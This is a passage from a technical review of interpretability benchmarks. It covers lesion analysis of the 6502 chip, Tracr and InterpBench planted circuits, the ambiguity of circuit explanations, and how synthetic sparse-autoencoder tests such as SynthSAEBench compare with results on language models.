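*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to the MOS 6502, a computer chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari game console. Other researchers had worked out the chip's wiring from microscope photographs, so a program could simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from how transistors form logic gates, to how gates form adders and registers (small stores for numbers), to how these carry out a program's instructions.

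One of the analyses copied lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do without it. The chip's "behaviours" were three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

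Jonas and Kording describe the finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" among the 186 as "grossly misleading", because each transistor is part of some simple function, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose only Donkey Kong subtracts two numbers before it draws its first picture. Breaking the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two games running. Someone who concluded that the circuit was for Donkey Kong would expect a fourth game to run without it, and would be wrong if that game also subtracted.

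The lesion study correctly found that those 186 transistors were necessary for one game to reach its first picture, but not for the other two. If the answer key listed the transistors that each game needs to get that far, the study would get a perfect score. If the key listed what each transistor contributes to the chip's arithmetic and memory, the study would score close to zero. Complete knowledge of the chip doesn't determine which key to use, because that depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

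Other analyses produced results that were partly true but not very informative. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped predict later activity in another. The test correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but during Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. An analysis of all the transistors together found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory, but knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

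The study has limits as evidence about interpretability. Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of three games, and they say lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can usually choose inputs that isolate one operation, and they can replace a component's activation with another realistic one instead of jamming it.

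### Programs compiled into transformers

A neural network that runs a known program would be a closer equivalent of a language model. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately. Both add their results to the same lists, which together form the residual stream.

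The programs are in RASP, a small language that other researchers designed to match these parts. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head. One example computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". It marks each position with 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

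Tracr first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into a block of weights that Lindner and colleagues designed by hand, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Finally, it assembles the weight matrices. The compiled example has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the result. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation. The network also has an attention layer before them and an MLP after them that do nothing, because the architecture requires attention and MLP layers to alternate.

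We know how a Tracr network computes its output, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like it. No other variable uses the dimensions reserved for the marks, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights and activations are zero. Testing a method on a Tracr network therefore would not reveal whether it has trouble with overlapping features. A method tuned on many such networks might also come to depend on the zeros.

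Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the projection used for this compression. This produces superposition, but the parts of the network that did nothing before compression still do nothing.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) started with a Tracr network, whose program is known, and trained a larger transformer to compute the same thing in the same way. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs only one or two. Before training, the researchers assigned each working head of the Tracr network to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the corresponding MLP. The assigned components form the circuit, and the network should compute its answer without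 the others.

To make the assigned components do their jobs, they used interchange intervention training, which Geiger and others had developed earlier. Take a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The program runs on $b$, but one of its variables, $V^H$, takes the value it would have on $s$. The new network also runs on $b$, with the activations of the components assigned to that variable, $\Pi(V^H)$, copied from its run on $s$. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs:

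$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\; \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

Here $M^H$ is the program, $M^L$ is the network, and IntInv is the output after the interchange. In the example that counts "x", if the base is "xacx" and the source is "aaxa", the marks from the source are 0, 0, 1, 0, and the program uses them to output 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. The network should give the same output when the researcher copies the activation of the MLP assigned to the marks. If it does so for all pairs of inputs, the MLP's activation has the same effect in the network as the marks have in the program.

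This training never intervenes on the unassigned components, so it can miss their effects on the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the assigned component A computes $3x + 2$, the unassigned components B and C compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds up all three. B and C cancel, so the output is always right. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying A from the source gives $17 + 1 - 1 = 17$, as the program requires, so the training has nothing to correct. But copying only B from the source changes the output from 5 to $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$, so B affects the output although the answer key leaves it out.

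Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole by also changing unassigned components. The researchers choose one such component, $V^L$, copy its activation from the source input, and penalise the network if its output differs from the correct output for the base, $y_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)$$

In the example, this penalises the difference between 9 and 5. A third loss trains the network to give correct outputs when nobody intervenes. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed every interchange test on a separate set of inputs. Without the strict loss, changing components outside the circuit often changed the output. Adding the strict loss almost eliminated this problem, and the component with the largest effect changed only 9 per cent of outputs.

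The networks' weights also resemble those of normally trained transformers much more closely than Tracr's do. For the program that counts "x", the researchers compared the weight distribution in one part of each network with that of a normally trained transformer. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, the Tracr network scored 6.87 and the strictly trained one 0.16. This is only a rough check, because networks with similar weight distributions can still compute in very different ways.

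### How the discovery methods ranked

The benchmark tested five methods of circuit discovery. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards a connection if replacing the signal it carries barely changes the result. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without much harm, and a variant does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. A version with integrated gradients takes gradients at several points instead of one, which improves the estimate when the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size.

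Gupta and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a planted connection above one outside the circuit. ACDC did best overall. The last column below gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
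|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The paper's results don't show that ACDC is substantially better than the version of subnetwork probing that works on connections, although the paper concludes that it is substantially better than both versions. On the paper's own scale, even a small effect starts at 0.56, and a p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the ten pairs of methods compared. Every method except plain edge attribution patching also beat ACDC on a program that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

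ACDC clearly beats the component version of subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons had found the two about equally good, but they relied heavily on circuits that people had worked out by hand. The best known is a GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, which, for example, completes "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coin to" with "Anna". Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Changing the MLP in the first layer altered 99.9 per cent of outputs, but the answer key left this MLP out because the original study had not examined it, so a method that correctly reported it would have scored lower.

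### Three complications

Gupta and colleagues also tested their networks by setting one component's activation to zero, which they had not done during training. In these tests, components outside the planted circuit often affected the output. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing symbols, zeroing a component outside the circuit typically changed about three quarters of the outputs, and in one case changed all of them. In a spam detector, zeroing the circuit's components had no effect, although swapping their activations had changed the output every time. Zeroing one component outside the circuit changed 10 per cent of the detector's outputs.

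The strict loss allows this because an unassigned component can still contribute a constant. Suppose a network computes $3x + 2$ with one component that supplies $3x$ and an unassigned one that always supplies 2. Copying the unassigned component's activation from another input changes nothing, so the network passes the strict test. Setting it to zero lowers every output by 2, so a discovery method based on zeroing would report this component. That would count as a false discovery under the answer key, even though the network needs the constant. The method would correctly identify the necessary components, while the key correctly lists the ones that carry information about the input.

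Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. An activation of zero may never occur in normal use, so later layers may respond to it in ways that reveal little about how they normally function. Forcing a transistor to stay on has the same weakness.

Replacing an unassigned component's activation with its average is gentler, and had almost no effect when the researchers changed one component at a time. When they did this to all the unassigned components at once, the network that counts "x" no longer gave any output within 0.05 of the right value. The classification networks kept 63 to 100 per cent of their accuracy. Some of the planted circuits would therefore fail the usual test, which disables everything outside a circuit. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the unusual activations that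 result from changing many components together, and expect the same problem in realistic models.

The second complication is that the trained networks have very small gradients, perhaps because training continued until they passed every interchange test. This could put subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching at a disadvantage, because both rely on gradients, while ACDC does not. Gupta and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not run the kind of test that Kilosort's developers ran on the simulated waveforms. It can't be the full explanation, because edge attribution patching with integrated gradients also uses gradients and did about as well as ACDC.

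If small gradients are the cause, the benchmark is harder for some methods than real models are. That weakens the claim in *InterpBench* that a method that fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on large language models.

Finally, each network does only one task, whereas a language model does many with the same components. So Gupta and colleagues could not test whether a method can separate two circuits that share an attention head. They also did not use the networks to test SAEs, because the networks have so few features.

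Gupta and colleagues later added 69 networks, 59 of them based on programs from another collection, TracrBench. They also changed the training, partly following a suggestion by Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. The original version updated the weights after each of the three losses, but the new one adds the losses together, which makes training more stable. It also swaps a random half of the unassigned components at once instead of one. If only one were swapped, two unassigned components could still do work they aren't supposed to do, each taking over when the other was swapped. The revision makes the answer key more reliable, but the new networks still do one task each, so they aren't much more like language models.

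### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if all these problems were solved and a network certainly contained the planted circuit, other explanations of the same network could also be correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

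They first listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with all the other neurons and connections removed. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND (both inputs are 1) and OR (at least one is). On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543.

One circuit can have several interpretations. For example, a simple circuit might have two neurons, P and Q. P adds the two inputs. Q adds them, subtracts 0.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The circuit's output is $3P - 4Q$.

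| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

P is an OR gate if any value above zero counts as "on", and an AND gate if only a value of 2 counts. The same choice exists for Q, so one can say that P computes OR and Q computes AND, or the reverse. Either way, the output is on when the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off, and both accounts fit every row of the table. If the answer key contained only one account, a method that found the other would be marked wrong on both neurons.

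An interchange intervention can decide between these two accounts. We can run the network on 0 and 0, but copy P from a run on 1 and 0. P is now 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 3, which counts as on if the cutoff is 0.5. The output should be on if P is OR and Q is AND. If P is AND, P should still be off, and so should the output. The second account is therefore wrong about how the network responds to interventions, although it describes the ordinary activations correctly.

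However, interventions do not always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They accepted a match only if the network and the algorithm agreed after every interchange. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, even after excluding those that a more complete match already covered.

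These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit, and few people would call the second one a rival theory. But the finding that two different algorithms both pass every interchange test does not depend on how one counts circuits.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

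The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network that computes more should have fewer idle parts. The result suggests that networks with a single task and spare components, like those in *InterpBench*, may be especially likely to have several valid explanations. The strict loss rules out some of these explanations by stopping the spare components from doing useful work, but nobody can list all the explanations of a transformer to count how many remain.

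Language models are very different from networks that compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues' largest network distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They concede that the problem may be smaller in large models, but argue that anyone who believes it is smaller should show why.

### When the translation does the work

The algorithms in these searches had to match particular neurons. Many researchers relax this requirement because a network may spread a variable over many neurons. They look for an alignment map, a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, translates the result back into activations, and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps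 after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. It also assumes that the possible inputs can in principle be listed one by one, as texts can.

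Because no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. It can then compute the algorithm's variables itself and, after a swap, select activations that lead to the required output. This gives a perfect score even though the map has done the computation.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tried to match Pythia language models of several sizes to a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the most complex map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly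 in line with the model's performance.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In another task, one algorithm's accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it failed. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, which a map that merely memorises should usually fail. An ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed this failure, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

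Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the proof's conclusion, but only by assuming that the network stores information linearly. If that assumption is false, the method may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the maps.

The planted circuits in *InterpBench* do not have this weakness, because Gupta and colleagues fixed the correspondence between program and network before training. But the method under test may have it, since a method with an unrestricted map could recover every planted algorithm perfectly and also "find" the same algorithms in networks that don't contain them.

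### Marking a different answer

Building a network to implement a program guarantees at most that the program is one valid description of the network. If a method returns a different description, the tester has to determine whether it is wrong or also valid, and can't do so just by comparing it with the program.

The scoring in *InterpBench* already allows for this in one respect. An attention head has separate parts that determine where it reads from and what it copies. The training fixed only what the whole head does, so different networks could divide the work between these parts differently. Gupta and colleagues therefore gave a method credit for the whole head if the method reported any part of it. This is fair, but the benchmark can't show whether a method that finds the right head is also right about how the head works.

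A tester could also test the method's answer with the same interventions used to certify the planted one. If the answer predicts every result correctly, the tester has no good reason to call it false, even if it names different components. The tester could then look for an intervention for which the two descriptions predict different results, as with P and Q. *InterpBench* makes this possible in principle, since anyone can run new interventions on its networks.

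The remedy for ambiguity depends on its cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which treats explanations as statistical estimates, distinguishes two causes. The data may be too weak to single out one explanation, or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient alone. Limiting the kinds of explanation a method may propose helps with weak data, much as requiring a linear map prevents the translation from performing the whole computation. It doesn't help if the network really has two mechanisms, because revealing them takes more targeted interventions.

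Some researchers would accept several answers. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to predict and control a network's behaviour, and they point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, a method shouldn't score lower for returning an equally accurate alternative. But the alternatives must agree on the cases that matter. If someone disables a component to stop a harmful behaviour, two circuits that had predicted the same outputs may then predict different results.

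## Do scores on planted features predict results on language models?

Two synthetic tests published in February 2026 gave very different results for much the same SAE designs. On SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the best SAE detected planted features with an F1 score of about 0.88. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted features in a smaller space and found that three of four designs recovered fewer than one in ten. In both tests, the features are directions that add up, as SAEs assume. A researcher using these tests to predict how an SAE will do on a language model would therefore get conflicting answers.

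### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The generator has 16,384 features and gives each a fixed direction $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space. It draws the directions at random, then adjusts them to reduce their overlap. Even so, a direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

For each sample, the generator first decides which features fire. Feature $i$ has a firing probability $p_i$, which falls from 0.4 for the most common feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. Most features are rare, as most words are in a text. The generator draws a number $g_i$ from a standard bell curve and switches the feature on if the number is high enough:

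$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the value below which a given share of draws from a standard normal distribution fall. The threshold is 0.25 for the most common feature and 3.29 for the rarest.

If the numbers $g_i$ were independent, the features would fire independently too. The generator instead builds each number partly from 25 random factors that all features share:

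$$g_i = \sum_{j=1}^{25} F_{ij}\,\epsilon_j + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i$$

The factors $\epsilon_j$ are the same for every feature in a sample, while $\eta_i$ is specific to feature $i$. The weights $F_{ij}$ are fixed random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\delta_i$ brings the total variance to 1. Two features with similar weights fire together more often than they would by chance. The effect is mild, since the correlation between two features' numbers is typically only about 0.05 in either direction.

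The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. If "animal" is a parent, its children might be "dog" and "bird". These rules cancel many firings, so the generator draws the lower features more often. If a parent fires on 10 per cent of samples and its child should fire on 2 per cent, the generator draws the child about 20 per cent of the time, plus a further correction because siblings can't fire together.

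Each firing feature then gets a strength:

$$c_i = z_i \max(0,\; \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\xi_i)$$

where $\xi_i$ is another draw from the bell curve. The average strength $\mu_i$ runs from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and the spread $\sigma_i$ differs between features. The generator also multiplies a child's strength by its parent's current strength, relative to the parent's average, so "dog" tends to be strong when "animal" is. The activation is the sum of the active directions plus a constant offset $b$:

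$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

On average, 34 features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the typical length of these vectors to one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, but had no such measurements for the other settings.

### What the SAEs recovered

SynthSAEBench grades the directions of an SAE and its firing separately. For directions, it pairs latents with planted features one to one and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the pairs:

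$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of features, and $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1. To score firing, the benchmark treats each latent as a detector of its closest planted feature and averages the F1 scores across latents. A latent counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

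Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, on 200 million samples. The standard SAE penalizes the sum of the latent activations. JumpReLU learns a threshold for every latent, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input from its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents as well as from all of them, which encourages it to put general concepts in the earliest latents. Matching Pursuit works without an encoder by picking the latent that overlaps most with the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on the remainder.

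The Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit explained more variance than any other design but did badly on both measures of recovery.

A latent can reduce the reconstruction error just because it happens to overlap with the remainder of the activation. If its cosine similarity with the remainder is 0.15, subtracting it removes about 2 per cent of the remainder's squared length. At 0.25, it removes about 6 per cent. Matching Pursuit selects latents by this overlap at every step. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. When they reduced the dimensions, and so increased the overlap, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but had lower MCC and F1.

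For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, with the true firings as labels. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. This comparison favours the probes, because the SAEs had neither labels nor thresholds tuned for F1. But it shows that one direction and one threshold are enough to detect nearly every common feature, so the SAEs' errors can't be due only to the overlap between directions.

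Supervised probes also beat SAEs on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of SAE probes with plain logistic regression by Kantamneni and colleagues. The SAE probes did worse when labelled data were scarce, when labels were wrong and when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

### A test that most SAEs failed

Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The features fired independently, which should make them easier to tell apart. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data.

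In the simpler version, every feature fired on 0.625 per cent of inputs. By the 0.8 rule for cosine similarity, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. These SAEs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. It keeps 20 latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for wrong solutions.

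In the other version, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

The firing rates largely explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. With this distribution, the most common 9 per cent of features produce about 59 per cent of all firings. Half of the features fire on fewer than one input in 2,000, so missing any one of them barely affects an SAE's overall reconstruction.

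That can't explain the simpler version, in which all features were equally common. The small number of dimensions probably matters more there. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with a given vector, which accounts for 12 per cent of the vector's squared length. Twenty latents that each removed 6 per cent of the remaining squared length would together account for 71 per cent of the original. So even a dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct well if the SAE selects the right ones for each input. In the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench, the best of 4,096 random directions accounts for less than 2 per cent, so wrong directions help reconstruction much less.

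### Why the two tests disagree

The tests use SAEs of different widths and score them differently. The SAEs on SynthSAEBench have one latent for every four features. A perfect SAE of this size would have an MCC of 1, because the 12,288 features without a matching latent are left out of the score. By Korznikov and colleagues' rule, the same SAE would have recovered only 25 per cent of the features. Their own SAEs had enough latents for every feature, and each rare feature that an SAE missed lowered its score. Both sets of results are compatible with SAEs that learn common features fairly well and rare ones badly.

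The smaller test is also harder because its active features interfere with each other more. Each active feature overlaps slightly with the others. If $k$ features of similar strength are active in $n$ dimensions, the interference with any one of them is roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ times that feature's strength. This ratio is 0.21 for SynthSAEBench and 0.45 for the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

A second measure comes from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If $k$ of $m$ values are non-zero, the number of measurements has to grow in proportion to

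$$k \ln(m/k)$$

Elhage and colleagues used this result to argue that superposition has an upper limit. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) compares the result with the sizes of real embeddings, leaving out the constant factor. The same rough comparison works for the synthetic tests, with dimensions in place of measurements. Korznikov and colleagues used 100 dimensions, and $20 \ln(3{,}200/20)$ is about 101. SynthSAEBench has 768 dimensions, and $34 \ln(16{,}384/34)$ is about 210. Relative to these values, SynthSAEBench has nearly four times as many dimensions as the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

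TopK's 99.9 per cent shows that recovery is possible even when the ratio is near 1. The formula omits a constant, and it describes a different task: working out which features are active in a single activation when all the directions are known. An SAE has to learn the directions, but it can use millions of activations to do so. Shi and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how the directions are arranged, so researchers would need to check the arrangement before applying the guarantee to a trained network.

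The ratio doesn't reliably predict an SAE's success either. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 16 synthetic tests in 768 dimensions with about 60 active features. They varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and how much more common some features were than others. They measured the average cosine similarity between planted features and their matched latents.

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Active | $k \ln(m/k)$ | Dimensions divided by $k \ln(m/k)$ |
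|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 101 | 1.0 |
| Choi and colleagues, most features | 768 | 12,288 | 60 | 319 | 2.4 |
| Choi and colleagues, fewest features | 768 | 3,072 | 60 | 236 | 3.3 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 3.7 |

With equally common features, TopK's average similarity was 0.98 for 3,072 features but only 0.18 for 12,288, which is barely better than random directions. Yet TopK had succeeded in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, where the ratio was much less favourable. The amount of training data might partly explain this. Choi and colleagues made five passes over a million different activations, while each SAE on SynthSAEBench was trained on 200 million.

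Choi and colleagues also tested their own method, ConSDL, which recovered almost all the features in all 16 settings. For each activation, ConSDL solves a separate optimisation problem to find a small set of latents that reconstructs it, instead of using an encoder. It updates the dictionary only afterwards. The data therefore contained enough information, and the ordinary SAEs failed because of the method or its training.

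A better encoder alone would not have been enough. When Choi and colleagues kept a trained dictionary and recalculated only the latent activations, the results improved a lot if the dictionary was good. The correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for a standard SAE with 3,072 features, but stayed at 0.02 for TopK with 12,288 features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) similarly reports that replacing the encoder hardly improved recovery because the dictionary's directions were wrong. In that study, a method without an encoder also failed to learn the dictionary when there were 5,000 features, so removing the encoder isn't always enough.

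Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences between settings could explain why some synthetic studies report success and others failure.

Even tests that use the same generator can produce contradictory rankings. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with the training settings from their own test. They scored recovery by taking each feature's highest similarity with any latent and averaging across features.

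| Design | Recovery, 20 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

Matryoshka SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found best, came last, and TopK, which they had not tested, came first. The studies used different scores and different numbers of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit the synthetic data and given the Matryoshka SAEs an extra training objective that reduced the number of unused latents. A ranking on SynthSAEBench therefore depends on how carefully each SAE was trained, and it may be weak evidence about the designs in general.

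### Old findings in new data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that "performance on SynthSAEBench transfers to results on real LLM SAEs". Their evidence is that the benchmark reproduces five earlier findings on language models. Two of these come from SAEBench, a widely used collection of proxy metrics for SAEs.

| Finding on language models | Result on SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction | Best MCC and F1, poor reconstruction |
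| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on SAEBench | Best reconstruction, poor MCC and F1 |
| Supervised probes beat SAEs | F1 of 0.974 against 0.88 |
| More active latents raise recall and lower precision | The same trade-off |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU are about equally good | Nearly identical F1 with 20 or 25 active latents |

This is a useful check, since a generator that produced the opposite results would be hard to take seriously. But it isn't a prediction, because the researchers knew all five findings when they built the benchmark. Chanin himself had reported the one about Matching Pursuit in 2025. The generator has so many settings that they could easily have stopped adjusting it once the results looked familiar, without intending to tune it.

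When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the firing rates, the spread of the strengths and the depth of the trees, Matryoshka SAEs generally still led in recovery and Matching Pursuit in reconstruction. The main exception was that standard SAEs had the best MCC when strengths varied widely. So the agreement with language models probably doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings.

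Some of the five findings would appear in almost any synthetic test. Probes that learn from labels should beat a method that doesn't use them. When more latents fire, they will usually catch more true firings and raise more false alarms. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both end up comparing each latent with a threshold, so their roughly equal performance is unsurprising.

The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs are more informative, because the designs with better reconstruction could just as well have had better recovery. But the Matryoshka design suits data in which general features have more specific ones below them, and the generator contains 128 trees of such features. Its success might show only that it works on the structure it was designed for. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which has no trees, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK.

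TopK may be a case where scores on planted features don't predict results on language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and found that versions with partly random, frozen weights scored about as well as the fully trained one. They conclude that TopK's lead on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. That conclusion goes too far, because if the scores on Gemma can't distinguish a trained SAE from a largely random one, they also can't show whether TopK recovers the model's features better than other designs do.

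### New methods as a test of transfer

A better test would be to find a new method that outperforms existing methods on planted features, then check whether it also outperforms them on a language model. Two studies from October 2026 come close to doing this.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), including Chanin, introduced a method called BeFOND. It works out which latents are active over several rounds. In each round, a latent that already explains part of the activation suppresses others that overlap with it. Their example is a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely, and because rain would account for the wet lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely. An ordinary encoder computes each latent from one fixed direction, and they prove that this can't give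 a feature's exact probability if the feature's direction partly overlaps with another's.

BeFOND also corrects for rare features. Ordinary training changes a latent's direction less if the latent seldom fires, because fewer inputs contribute to the change. BeFOND's learning rule approximately divides out this difference in frequency.

On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap. Vafaii and colleagues then gave all methods 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, so that the rare features counted too. BeFOND again had the best MCC and F1, including on the rarest quarter of the features.

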